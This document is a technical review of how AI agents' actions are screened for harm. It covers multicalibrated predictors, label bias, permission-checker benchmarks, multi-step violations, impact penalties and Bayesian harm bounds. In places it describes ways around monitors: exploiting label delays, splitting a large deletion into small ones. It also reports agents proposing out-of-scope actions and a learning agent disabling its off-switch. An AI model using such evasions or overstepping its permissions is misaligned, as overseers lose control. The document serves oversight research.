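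Even a predictor that passes every test on D(f) may not make the agent safer than the heuristic would. The Brier proof works on any distribution, so such a predictor matches every listed heuristic on D(f). But if the heuristic had screened the agent's actions, the agent would have faced different restrictions, and its actions would have come from D(h). For example, blocking every big change might leave the agent doing routine work with an objection rate of 1%. With the predictor and a blocking threshold of 10%, the agent might instead take actions with an objection rate of 5%, all correctly scored at 5%. People would then object five times as often, even though the predictor is accurate. Christiano's conclusion was about how the agent behaves, so it requires comparing D(f) with D(h), which the theorem does not do.

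Perdomo shows that the gap can be as large as possible. In a simple case, reviewers object to everything scored above 50% and nothing scored below it, and toss a coin at exactly 50%. A predictor that scores everything at 50% is perfectly multicalibrated, but its Brier loss is 0.25. Every other constant score has a lower loss, because the reviewers then object either always or never, whichever the score is closer to.

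### Learning while the agent acts

Online multicalibration drops the assumption that actions come from a fixed distribution. *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (2023) defines it as a game. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, and an opponent who sees it chooses any distribution of actions and labels. The learner then receives the label and updates. The guarantee holds for every sequence of actions, including one chosen by an agent trying to make the predictor fail.

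Over T actions, the total multicalibration error is about T^(2/3), so the average error falls as T^(−1/3). The rate again comes from balancing rounding errors against chance errors. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can do better in general. The proof constructs a difficult case with three subclasses, for scores well above the true rate, well below it and close to it. A learner that adjusts its scores to cancel out earlier errors incurs errors in the first two, and chance errors build up in the third.

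Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average error is 0.1 after 1,000 actions, 0.01 after a million and 0.001 after a billion. As *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out, the error shrinks with the same exponent as for a random sample, so protecting against a hostile sequence requires little extra data.

The comparison with heuristics needs only the listed tests. Noarov and Roth's method of scoring actions one at a time also works on any sequence, and its average error on those tests falls faster, as √(log M/T). With M = 10,050 tests and T = 1,000,000 actions, that error is about 0.003. By the Brier proof, the predictor's total loss over the million actions is then at most about 12,000 above any listed heuristic's. This is an impressive guarantee against an opponent, but a predictor that scores every action at zero also meets it if only 1,000 of the million actions are objectionable.

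In practice, a learner may catch a crude exploit much sooner. If the scores were accurate, two actions in a row scored at 0.1% would both draw objections only about once in a million pairs, so the learner can soon detect an agent that keeps using the same shortcut. But the labels arrive only after the learner has scored the action, and often after the action has run. If the labels take a week, the agent can use the shortcut for a week. An agent with a hundred unrelated shortcuts can cause harm a hundred times before the learner has seen an example of each, and one of those harms may be irreversible.

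## What if the labels, the inputs or the list of subclasses leave the harm out?

A predictor can pass every test and still miss a harm, even if the agent's actions never change. Reviewers may overlook the harm, the predictor may lack the information needed to detect it, or the harm may fall in a subclass that nobody listed. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not solve any of these problems.

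### Harms the judge overlooks

The label records whether the judge objects, so a harmful action that the judge overlooks is treated as correctly labelled safe. Suppose an agent changes access settings 1,000 times, and 100 of the changes expose private data. Because the settings are cryptic, reviewers object to only 10 of those 100. A predictor that scores every access change at 1% is then perfectly multicalibrated on this subclass, although the harm rate is 10%. Collecting more verdicts from the same reviewers would not correct this error.

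Now suppose a security team that has investigated past leaks sets a heuristic at 10% for every access change. Let u be 1 if an action is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

excess loss on harm = excess loss on verdicts + 2E[(f − h)(y − u) | g]

Measured against the verdicts, the predictor's loss is 0.0081 lower than the heuristic's. The last term adds 2 × (−0.09) × (−0.09) = 0.0162, so measured against actual harm, the predictor's loss is 0.0081 higher. The theorem limits the predictor's excess loss on the verdicts but doesn't limit the last term. A heuristic fitted to the same verdicts would share the mistake, but a rule like "block every access change" doesn't use verdicts.

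Random errors do much less damage. If reviewers press the wrong button 5% of the time, whatever the action, an action with harm probability p has an objection rate of 0.05 + 0.9p. The scores are off, but they still rank actions correctly, and anyone who knows the error rate can recover p. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) that if the labels differ from the true outcome only by noise unrelated to the inputs, adding inputs never makes the ideal predictor worse at predicting the true outcome.

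When labels have systematic errors, extra information can make a predictor worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare a predictor that uses every input with one that leaves an input out. Both predict the labels as well as their inputs allow. The simpler predictor does at least as well on the true outcome if, among cases it cannot tell apart, the richer predictor's scores are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with that outcome.

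Suppose half of an agent's big changes come with a long explanation, which reassures reviewers. They object to 10% of the explained changes and 30% of the unexplained ones, but 30% of the explained changes and 10% of the unexplained ones are actually harmful. A predictor that uses the explanations to predict objections has a loss of 0.19 on actual harm. An impact heuristic that gives every big change 20% has a loss of 0.16. Christiano's conclusion is then false for harm, even though it holds for verdicts.

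This happens with real data too. Some hospitals choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, although they aim to find those with the greatest medical need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs from a synthetic copy of real patient records. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The simpler model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had.

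The error can also be larger for some subclasses than for others. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a model predicts doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. Compared with a standard that also counts blood tests, its scores are too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

No test on the verdicts can reveal such a problem. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) states that label bias "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone", because it depends on what the labels were supposed to measure. Someone has to investigate what the actions did. A thorough investigation of 100 randomly chosen access changes would find about ten harmful ones, compared with the one expected from the scores.

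Until then, a developer can ask how large the error would have to be to matter. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for tools that predict whether defendants will be arrested again, and finds that a small bias in who gets arrested would overturn the conclusion that one of them is well calibrated. If reviewers of an agent's actions overlook a share m of the harmful ones and never object to harmless ones, a calibrated score v means a true harm rate of v/(1 − m). The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so with labels from reviewers like them, a score of 1% would mean a true harm rate of about 7%.

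Asking several reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. A majority vote is not enough, because if three reviewers each independently catch 60% of harms, the majority catches only 65%. Hanada and Futami (2026) describe a better method in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. Suppose a reviewer objects to a share b of harmful actions and a share a of harmless ones. Among actions with a harm rate of p, the reviewer's objection rate is a + (b − a)p, so

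p = (objection rate − a) / (b − a)

With three or more independent reviewers, the pattern of their agreements is enough to estimate a and b, even if nobody knows which actions were harmful. Hanada and Futami tested this on mortgage records with simulated reviewers. Recalibrating a predictor to the reviewers' average verdict raised its true calibration error from 6.4 to 11.4 percentage points, while recalibrating it to the corrected verdicts lowered the error to 0.8. But the method assumes reviewers err independently. If they all find the same setting hard to understand, their agreement looks like evidence that the change is safe.

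Incident reports offer another check. Futami and Ishida (2026) show in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* how to measure multicalibration error from confirmed positive cases and unlabelled data. For the simplest test, the error on subclass g is

(overall harm rate) × (share of incidents in g) − E[g(x)f(x)]

Suppose 2% of all actions are harmful, half of the confirmed incidents involve access changes, and access changes are a tenth of all actions. Harmful access changes are then 1% of all actions, so 10% of access changes are harmful. If the predictor scores access changes at 1%, it is 9 percentage points too low within that subclass, or 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009 when weighted by the subclass's share of all actions. This calculation works only if the incidents are a random sample of harmful actions and someone knows the overall harm rate. Futami and Ishida name the need for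 reliable rates as a main limitation.

Developers should fix the labels before collecting more. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) finds that even fairly weak bias in a disadvantaged group's labels can leave that group worse off than if it were absent from the training data.

### Information the predictor lacks

The theorem compares f only with heuristics that use the same x. If the verdict depends on a fact outside x, the best predictor that uses only x gives each action the average verdict among actions with the same x. Suppose people object to half of a set of identical-looking commands, depending on who owns the files. No predictor without the owner's name can have a loss below 0.25 on these commands, while a simple rule that uses the name can have a loss of zero.

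Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. It contains fifty operations, such as issuing a refund, each in two situations where the agent has valid permission and two where it doesn't. Two of the eight systems tested got all 160 test cases right. Both were language models given the evidence about permission and instructed to apply the policy. Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, received the same evidence but let through 72 of the 80 forbidden requests. Its categories concern harmful content and not permission, so supplying the missing fact doesn't help a predictor built to detect something else.

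In real use, the missing fact is often a rule that the user never stated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The main test used 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's reference answer allows deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the checker approved it.

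The checkers approved 54% to 93% of such out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of authorised ones. They did not block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

Stronger models didn't solve this. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded actions again, this time to a more capable model from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage of checking. The system treats a refusal as a block.

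More context didn't help by itself either. In a common checking procedure run with nine models, the miss rate was 58% with the standard inputs, 62% with the outputs of earlier commands added, and 59% with details such as each file's owner added as well. This is because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor those outputs, and a checker can't use a file's owner to detect a violation without the rule that makes ownership relevant.

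Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and rechecked the same actions.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

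Both kinds of error fell, as you would expect if the checkers had lacked information and not just been too lenient. The extra context became useful once the rules were explicit. In the common procedure, stating the rules cut misses to 9%, adding command outputs cut them to 2%, and adding details of the targets cut them to 1%. Outputs helped most with job cancellations, where the command contains only a job number. With the rules stated, the procedure missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without outputs and 4% with them.

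Some of the remaining misses came from something like an impact heuristic. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, yet approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

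When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Stating the rules would probably work less well in practice, because Yang and colleagues took the rules from the reference answers, which ensured that the rules were complete and correct. The benchmark's requests are also deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rates may not be typical of everyday use.

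A multicalibrated predictor would have handled the missing rules differently. Codex's checker reviewed 200 operations actions and approved 91% of them, although 84 of the 200 were out of scope. If a predictor trained on such cases could not tell them apart, it would score them all at about 42%, and a screen with a lower threshold would stop every one and ask the user. That would cause many false alarms, but Christiano expected this caution from an uncertain agent.

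A developer can test whether a predictor lacks information by checking whether a better-informed person can distinguish actions that the predictor can't. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use multicalibration to divide cases into sets within which no model from a chosen class predicts the outcome much better than a constant. If a person's judgments correlate with the outcome within such a set, they add predictive information. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple regression on those judgments then beats every model in the class on that set by at least four times the squared covariance between the judgments and the outcome, minus a small error term.

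They applied this to eight leading models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays. Overall, radiologists were about as accurate as the models. But all eight models predicted a collapsed lung for 148 of the 500 images, and in this set one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients while still detecting 84.0% of the collapsed lungs. The radiologists had only the same X-rays, so the models had missed information in their inputs. In a second experiment, the models had less information than the people. People looked at photographs of teams and guessed whether each had solved a puzzle, while the models received only 33 features extracted from the photographs. The best model was more accurate than the people (72.2% against at most 67.3%), but the people's guesses still helped distinguish between teams with similar scores.

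For a harm predictor, the same test could use a few hundred actions with scores near 5% and a reviewer who can read the ticket and look up the file's owner. If this reviewer's objections predict which actions turn out to be harmful, the developer should expand x to include the information the reviewer relied on. If the missing fact is a rule that only the user knows, the agent has to ask the user.

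### Subclasses that nobody listed

Multicalibration limits the predictor's errors only on listed subclasses, and a serious error can go unnoticed within one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied a model that detects pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung, on chest X-rays. The model had a 0.87 chance of ranking a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. But 80% of the patients with the condition already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, which is visible on the X-ray. The chance was 0.94 for patients with a drain but only 0.77 for untreated patients, who were in the most danger.

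A harm predictor could learn a similar shortcut. Suppose the tools an agent uses print a warning before four out of five harmful deletions. A predictor that relies on the warning might catch 95% of the harmful deletions with a warning and half of those without one. An auditor who hasn't listed "deletions without a warning" as a subclass would see only the overall catch rate of 86%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden subclasses. Experts can write a fuller list beforehand, but they will leave out any they don't think of. Someone can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how a radiologist discovered the problem with drains, but rare patterns are easy to miss. An algorithm can also group similar cases and compare error rates. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, a strong clue for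 a person reviewing the groups. On a set of bone X-rays, the groups had nearly the same mix of known subclasses, so the method revealed little.

Listing more subclasses helps even if none matches the hidden one exactly. Suppose a hidden subclass s differs from some listed subclass on a share δ of all actions. The losses on each of those actions differ by at most 1, so

excess loss within s ≤ (4α + δ) / P(s)

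If s contains 2% of all actions and δ is 0.1%, the mismatch adds at most 0.05 to the slack. A longer list makes a close match more likely, which is partly why Tosh and Hsu allow infinite lists.

But a list can use only features that someone has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing cases by recorded attributes cannot find failures with unrecorded causes, such as a property of the image. Grouping cases by a network's internal features may also fail, because training makes the network insensitive to variation that seems irrelevant. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors often don't correspond to the information developers have. For an agent, the remedy is to record more about each action, such as who owns the target and whether a backup exists, before anyone knows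 which details will matter.

People can also create unlisted subclasses by choosing when to trust the predictor. If an engineer ignores the score for code they know well, the predictor's accuracy matters only for the rest of their work. Alur and colleagues show that if a simple rule describes when each person trusts the predictor, a developer can serve them all with one predictor by adding those rules to the list.

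### Harm spread over several steps

A sequence of actions can be a harmful violation even when each step looks safe by itself. For example, an agent may read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to a client. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied such sequences in *SafetyDrift*. They ran an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and compared several monitors on 72 runs, 38 of which ended in a violation.

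| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the three most recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Record of the whole run | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The most successful monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It then looks up how often earlier runs in the same state led to a violation within a few steps. Part of its advantage over the language models comes from the test's design, because Dhodapkar and Pishori define a violation by rules about the same three facts, and the language models did not receive that record. The comparison doesn't show that the monitor would beat a language model that had the rules and the full history.

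The multicalibration tests can miss such a sequence in three ways. If the judge sees one step at a time, it labels every step "fine". If the judge sees the history but the predictor's inputs leave it out, the predictor gives the average rate of objections. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails follow the reading of a confidential file, and people object to 40 of those and to no others. A predictor that is given only the email predicts a 4% chance of objection for each one, so a screen with a 10% threshold lets them all through. And if the predictor has the history but "emails after reading a confidential file" is not on the list of subclasses, nothing guarantees that it uses the history well.

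The simplest repair is to add a summary of the run so far to each step's x, and to ask the judge whether the step is acceptable given that history. A developer could also predict whether the run will end in a violation if it continues. The list of subclasses then needs to include types of task, because the risk can differ greatly between them. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, an agent that had reached a mildly risky state had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps overall, but the chance was 85% in research and communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging. Predicting how runs end also requires many labelled runs, and the study's 2,947 steps came from only 357 runs.

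*StepSafe* (2026) points out that labelling only whole runs also doesn't show which step called for intervention. Training on these outcome labels also penalises a monitor for correctly letting the agent continue before there was any sign of risk.

In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to stop an agent at the right time. For each of 1,139 simulated runs, they marked the first visible sign of danger and the step at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor succeeded if it stopped the agent between those two points and named the right kind of risk. The best of 16 language models, GPT-4o, succeeded in 40.74% of runs and stopped the agent too early in 31%. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 47% of runs and too late in fewer than 1%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Every run contained a real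 hazard, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor would stop a harmless run.

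## Do hand-specified impact measures or Bayesian harm bounds hold where this guarantee fails?

The guarantee for a multicalibrated predictor covers only the kinds of action in its labelled sample. A hand-specified impact measure needs no labels, so new actions cannot invalidate it in the same way, but the published measures depend on a baseline that nobody knows how to choose in general. A Bayesian harm bound also covers new actions if one of the theories it uses is true, but it can block nearly every action. An easier protection is to keep the predictor and also block whatever a simple heuristic would block.

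### Relative reachability

Two published measures define impact as a change in what the agent could still do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state s that follows the agent's action with a baseline state b, such as the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Let R(s; z) measure how easily the agent can get from s to another state z. It is γᴺ if the quickest route takes N steps, with γ slightly below 1, and zero if there is no route. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states z:

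d(s; b) = average of max(R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The agent maximises its reward minus a multiple of this penalty.

Suppose a file can be in folder A, in folder B, in an archive or permanently deleted, and any possible move takes one step. The file starts in A, and γ is 0.9. Moving it to B makes A one step further away and nothing else harder to reach, so the penalty is 0.1/4 = 0.025. Deleting it makes A, B and the archive unreachable, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.7.

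Earlier methods penalized the agent only for losing the ability to return to the starting state, so breaking one vase carried the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared this penalty with relative reachability in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way and cannot restore the original position whichever way it pushes. With the older penalty, it took the shortest path and jammed the box in a corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved.

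Other grid worlds tested different baselines. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating it would have made some states unreachable. With a baseline in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems.

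### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could earn under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

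Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The method divides this by the total Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from the reward.

Unlike the version of relative reachability above, this penalty also counts gains in ability, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent that is about to be switched off from disabling the switch. Disabling it would let the agent keep abilities it was going to lose.

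Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, and it avoided the side effect in all of them. Relative reachability, with the never-acted baseline and a penalty only for losses, failed two: it disabled the off-switch in one and put the vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five with their own baseline and with gains counted, so the result reflects those two choices more than any advantage of goals over states. The agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned by trial and error disabled its off-switch.

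*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moves to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which an agent can wreck fragile cell patterns just by walking near them. It uses a single auxiliary goal, produced by a network trained on random exploration. The table compares the penalized agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

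| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer fragile cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more fragile cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a measure that contains no information about which cells matter. But the agents were tested in the environments they had trained in, and a cruder penalty on any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects in two of the four tasks. Where new cells appeared at random, though, agents trained with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward. The weight λ also has to be chosen carefully, because the agent stopped moving when Turner and colleagues raised it far enough.

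### What "doing nothing" leaves out

Both measures treat doing nothing as the safe baseline, but it is often unsafe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that if the car would crash under the baseline, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, a coding agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave the application unusable.

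The stepwise baseline also fails to reward an agent for preventing delayed harm from its own earlier actions. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping. "Doing nothing" now means leaving the door open, so the baseline includes the wind blowing in and knocking over a vase. Closing the door would prevent that, but the measure gives the agent no credit for it and may even penalise it. Krakovna told AXRP that this example had changed her mind about the stepwise baseline, and that she had no good replacement. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) derives a similar penalty by assuming that people will want to do other things in the same environment later, but it leaves the choice of baseline outside its scope. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem is unsolved, because existing baselines either allow an agent to undo the benefits of its task or discourage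 it from cleaning up after itself.

Better prediction can make impact measures work worse. Because the world is chaotic, an agent that can foresee every consequence will find that almost every action has a large impact. Lindner and colleagues note that the agent then either does nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty, can cause real harm that the measure does not distinguish from a change in the weather.

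A measure needs some information about what people care about to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. In the file example, the penalty for deletion is 0.7 whether the file is someone's only photograph or a temporary log. Krakovna told AXRP that a useful measure that ignores human values is probably impossible. As one remedy, she and her colleagues suggest weighting each state by its importance, with weights learned from human feedback. The measure would then be partly a learned predictor, so mistakes in the feedback would affect it too.

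### Tuning the penalty from feedback

A recent method keeps the form of Turner's penalty and drops most of the machinery. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be small language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a designated fallback action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times the penalty. After each action the method observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates

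λ ← λ + η(ℓ − r)

where r is the target average loss and η sets the step size. A harmful action raises λ and makes the agent more cautious, and harmless ones gradually lower it.

Let λ̄ be a value of λ high enough that the agent always chooses the fallback, and λ₀ the starting value, which must not be far above λ̄. After T actions,

average loss ≤ r + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 11 percentage points after 100 actions and about 0.1 percentage points after 10,000.

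Overman and Bayati tested this on a text-based game whose choices carry ethical labels, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and five instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. The average loss, which counts avoidable violations, was 21.5% without a penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%. The agent's reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a difference within the noise.

The proof assumes that the fallback is always harmless, that the overseers score every other action differently from the fallback, and that someone observes the loss after each action. In the game, the fallback was whichever option had the fewest violations, so the method already had the judgment a harm predictor is supposed to supply. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A 0.1% target permits a thousand total losses in a million actions, and the method updates only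 after each one.

### The case for writing the measure by hand

Despite these faults, an explicit measure is worth wanting for several good reasons. The main reason Krakovna gave on AXRP was that people could read it. If one part of an agent's objective is meant to keep impact low, a developer can inspect that part even if some of its weights came from human feedback.

Krakovna and colleagues also expected a written penalty to be more robust than training by human oversight, but they did not test this. They reasoned that what an agent learns from oversight depends on how varied the supervised situations were and how well it generalises from them, both of which are hard to measure. Amodei and colleagues gave a reason to think the expectation plausible by suggesting that side effects may have more in common across tasks than goals do. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have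 different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early statement of attainable utility preservation, claims that impact does have a simple core. It proves that an action cannot change how well the agent can achieve its own goal without also changing how well it could achieve some other goal, because an action that makes certain observations more likely helps with every goal that rates those observations highly. If the penalty covers every goal a computer could represent, no useful plan escapes it entirely, however clever or unfamiliar the plan is. A multicalibration theorem gives no such guarantee for unfamiliar plans.

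But the theorem does not establish how large the penalty will be, and an action that helps the agent a lot might change the other goals only slightly. The main comparisons also used at most thirty random goals, and the SafeLife experiments used only one. Most importantly, the penalty depends on estimates of each Qᵢ. In SafeLife a neural network learned these from experience, so they may be inaccurate in a new situation even though the formula still applies.

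Christiano would reply that a learner can take any such measure as an input, but that input may not help after the distribution of actions changes. Suppose all the big changes in the training data were backups, and nobody objected to them. A predictor can pass every test by assigning zero harm to big changes. If a stronger agent then starts making big deletions, the predictor still receives the measure but gives it no weight, while a fixed rule against big changes would block the deletions.

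### Blocking when either one objects

A developer doesn't have to choose between the predictor and the rule. The screen can block an action whenever either of them would. It then misses an objectionable action only if both let it through, and it blocks a harmless one only if at least one of them does. So, on any set of proposed actions,

misses ≤ the smaller of the two numbers of misses

false alarms ≤ the sum of the two numbers of false alarms

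These limits hold for each action separately, so they hold on every distribution and in every subclass, including ones nobody listed. They hold whether "objectionable" refers to a reviewer's verdict or to actual harm, and they require no labels.

Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 1,000 are objectionable. The predictor misses 17% of these and raises false alarms on 0.4% of harmless actions, the same rates as Anthropic's full checker. A heuristic misses 40% and raises false alarms on 5%. If their misses are independent, a screen that flags an action when either one does misses 6.8% of the objectionable actions, or 68 instead of the predictor's 170. It adds at most about 50,000 false alarms, or 490 for each extra catch. If the heuristic catches only objectionable actions that the predictor already catches, the screen still adds most of those false alarms but has no extra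 catches.

On the training distribution, the extra blocking usually does more harm than good. Suppose that a missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, that 5% of actions are disputed, meaning the heuristic would block them and the predictor would not, and that 0.05% of the disputed actions are objectionable. For every thousand actions, the combined rule blocks 50 more than the predictor alone and prevents 0.025 misses on average, which is equivalent to avoiding 25 false alarms. Nearly all of the 50 blocks are false alarms, so the net loss is equivalent to about 25 false alarms. The developer can accept this loss in exchange for protection if the agent changes. If 1% of the disputed actions then become objectionable, the same 50 blocks prevent half a miss on average, equivalent to 500 false alarms, which far outweighs the false alarms they cause.

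Sending the disputed actions to a person is about as burdensome as blocking them, but it also produces labels that would show a rise in the objection rate among those actions.

An agent can still get past the combined screen by splitting one big deletion into many small ones, if each is within the deletion limit and the predictor doesn't notice the pattern. The comparison also assumes that both screens face the same proposals, although an agent may act differently under each. False alarms add up across heuristics. Twenty rules that each block 2% of harmless actions could together block 40% of them, so it makes sense to include only a few rules against severe harms in the screen. Claude Code's category of actions that the checker must never approve is a rule of this kind.

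### A bound from many theories

The either-objects rule limits misses only relative to the heuristic. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to limit the probability of harm itself. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world differ but all fit the evidence. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee acts on its most pessimistic estimate, it can never underestimate the risk.

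Real theories differ in credibility, so the method weights them. A theory here is a full account of how the observations arise, together with a probability of harm for each action. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which is multiplied after each observation by that observation's probability under the theory. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1. To find the credible theories, it ranks them from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one that has at least a share κ of the combined weight of itself and those above it.

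The theorem applies if the true theory is on the list and

κ < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action x,

true probability of harm from x ≤ highest probability of harm from x under any credible theory

Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9.5% and 0.5%, and the chance that a command causes harm under each is 0.1%, 1% and 60%, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.5%. With κ = 0.01, the third theory is not credible and the bound is 1%, but lowering κ to 0.001 makes that theory credible and raises the bound to 60%.

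The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose much of its weight. Let p(z) be the probability that the whole weighted mixture gives to the next observation z, and p*(z) the probability under the true theory. Observing z multiplies the true theory's weight by p*(z)/p(z), so it multiplies 1 divided by that weight by p(z)/p*(z). Since z really occurs with probability p*(z), the average of this last factor is at most

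Σ p*(z) × p(z)/p*(z) = Σ p(z) = 1

So the inverse of the true theory's weight does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior. This bound is greater than κ, and every theory with weight above κ is credible.

This argument doesn't require the actions to come from a fixed distribution, so the bound still applies when an agent changes its plans or picks the action that looks most useful. The multicalibration guarantee fails in these cases. Bengio and colleagues also prove that when observations are independent draws from one distribution, the theory with the highest product of weight and estimated harm is eventually enough on its own. They don't say how many observations this takes.

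### The experiment and the objections

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a game with ten possible actions. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features earn a reward, so there are 1,024 theories with equal prior weight. If the reward at any step is too high, the game "explodes" and ends, which imitates cases where profit conflicts with safety. Each game lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

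With κ near zero, the screen rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With κ near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a screen that used the weighted average of the theories' estimates, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The theorem applies only when κ is very small. The true theory's prior weight is 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires κ below 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. In the experiment, the bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but with large κ it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of harm was 50%.

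A loose threshold is unsafe even with perfect estimates. A screen that used the true probabilities and allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm still had many explosions. If every action carried a 10% risk, 93% of 25-step games would end in an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, and more data may not fix it. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1%, and a rival with a prior weight of 0.1% agrees with it about everything seen so far but predicts disaster if the agent ever installs a certain update. Until the agent installs the update, no observation can separate the two theories, so the rival keeps a tenth of the true theory's weight. A 95% guarantee needs κ below 0.0005, which keeps the rival credible, so the screen never allows the update and the evidence that could refute the rival never arrives.

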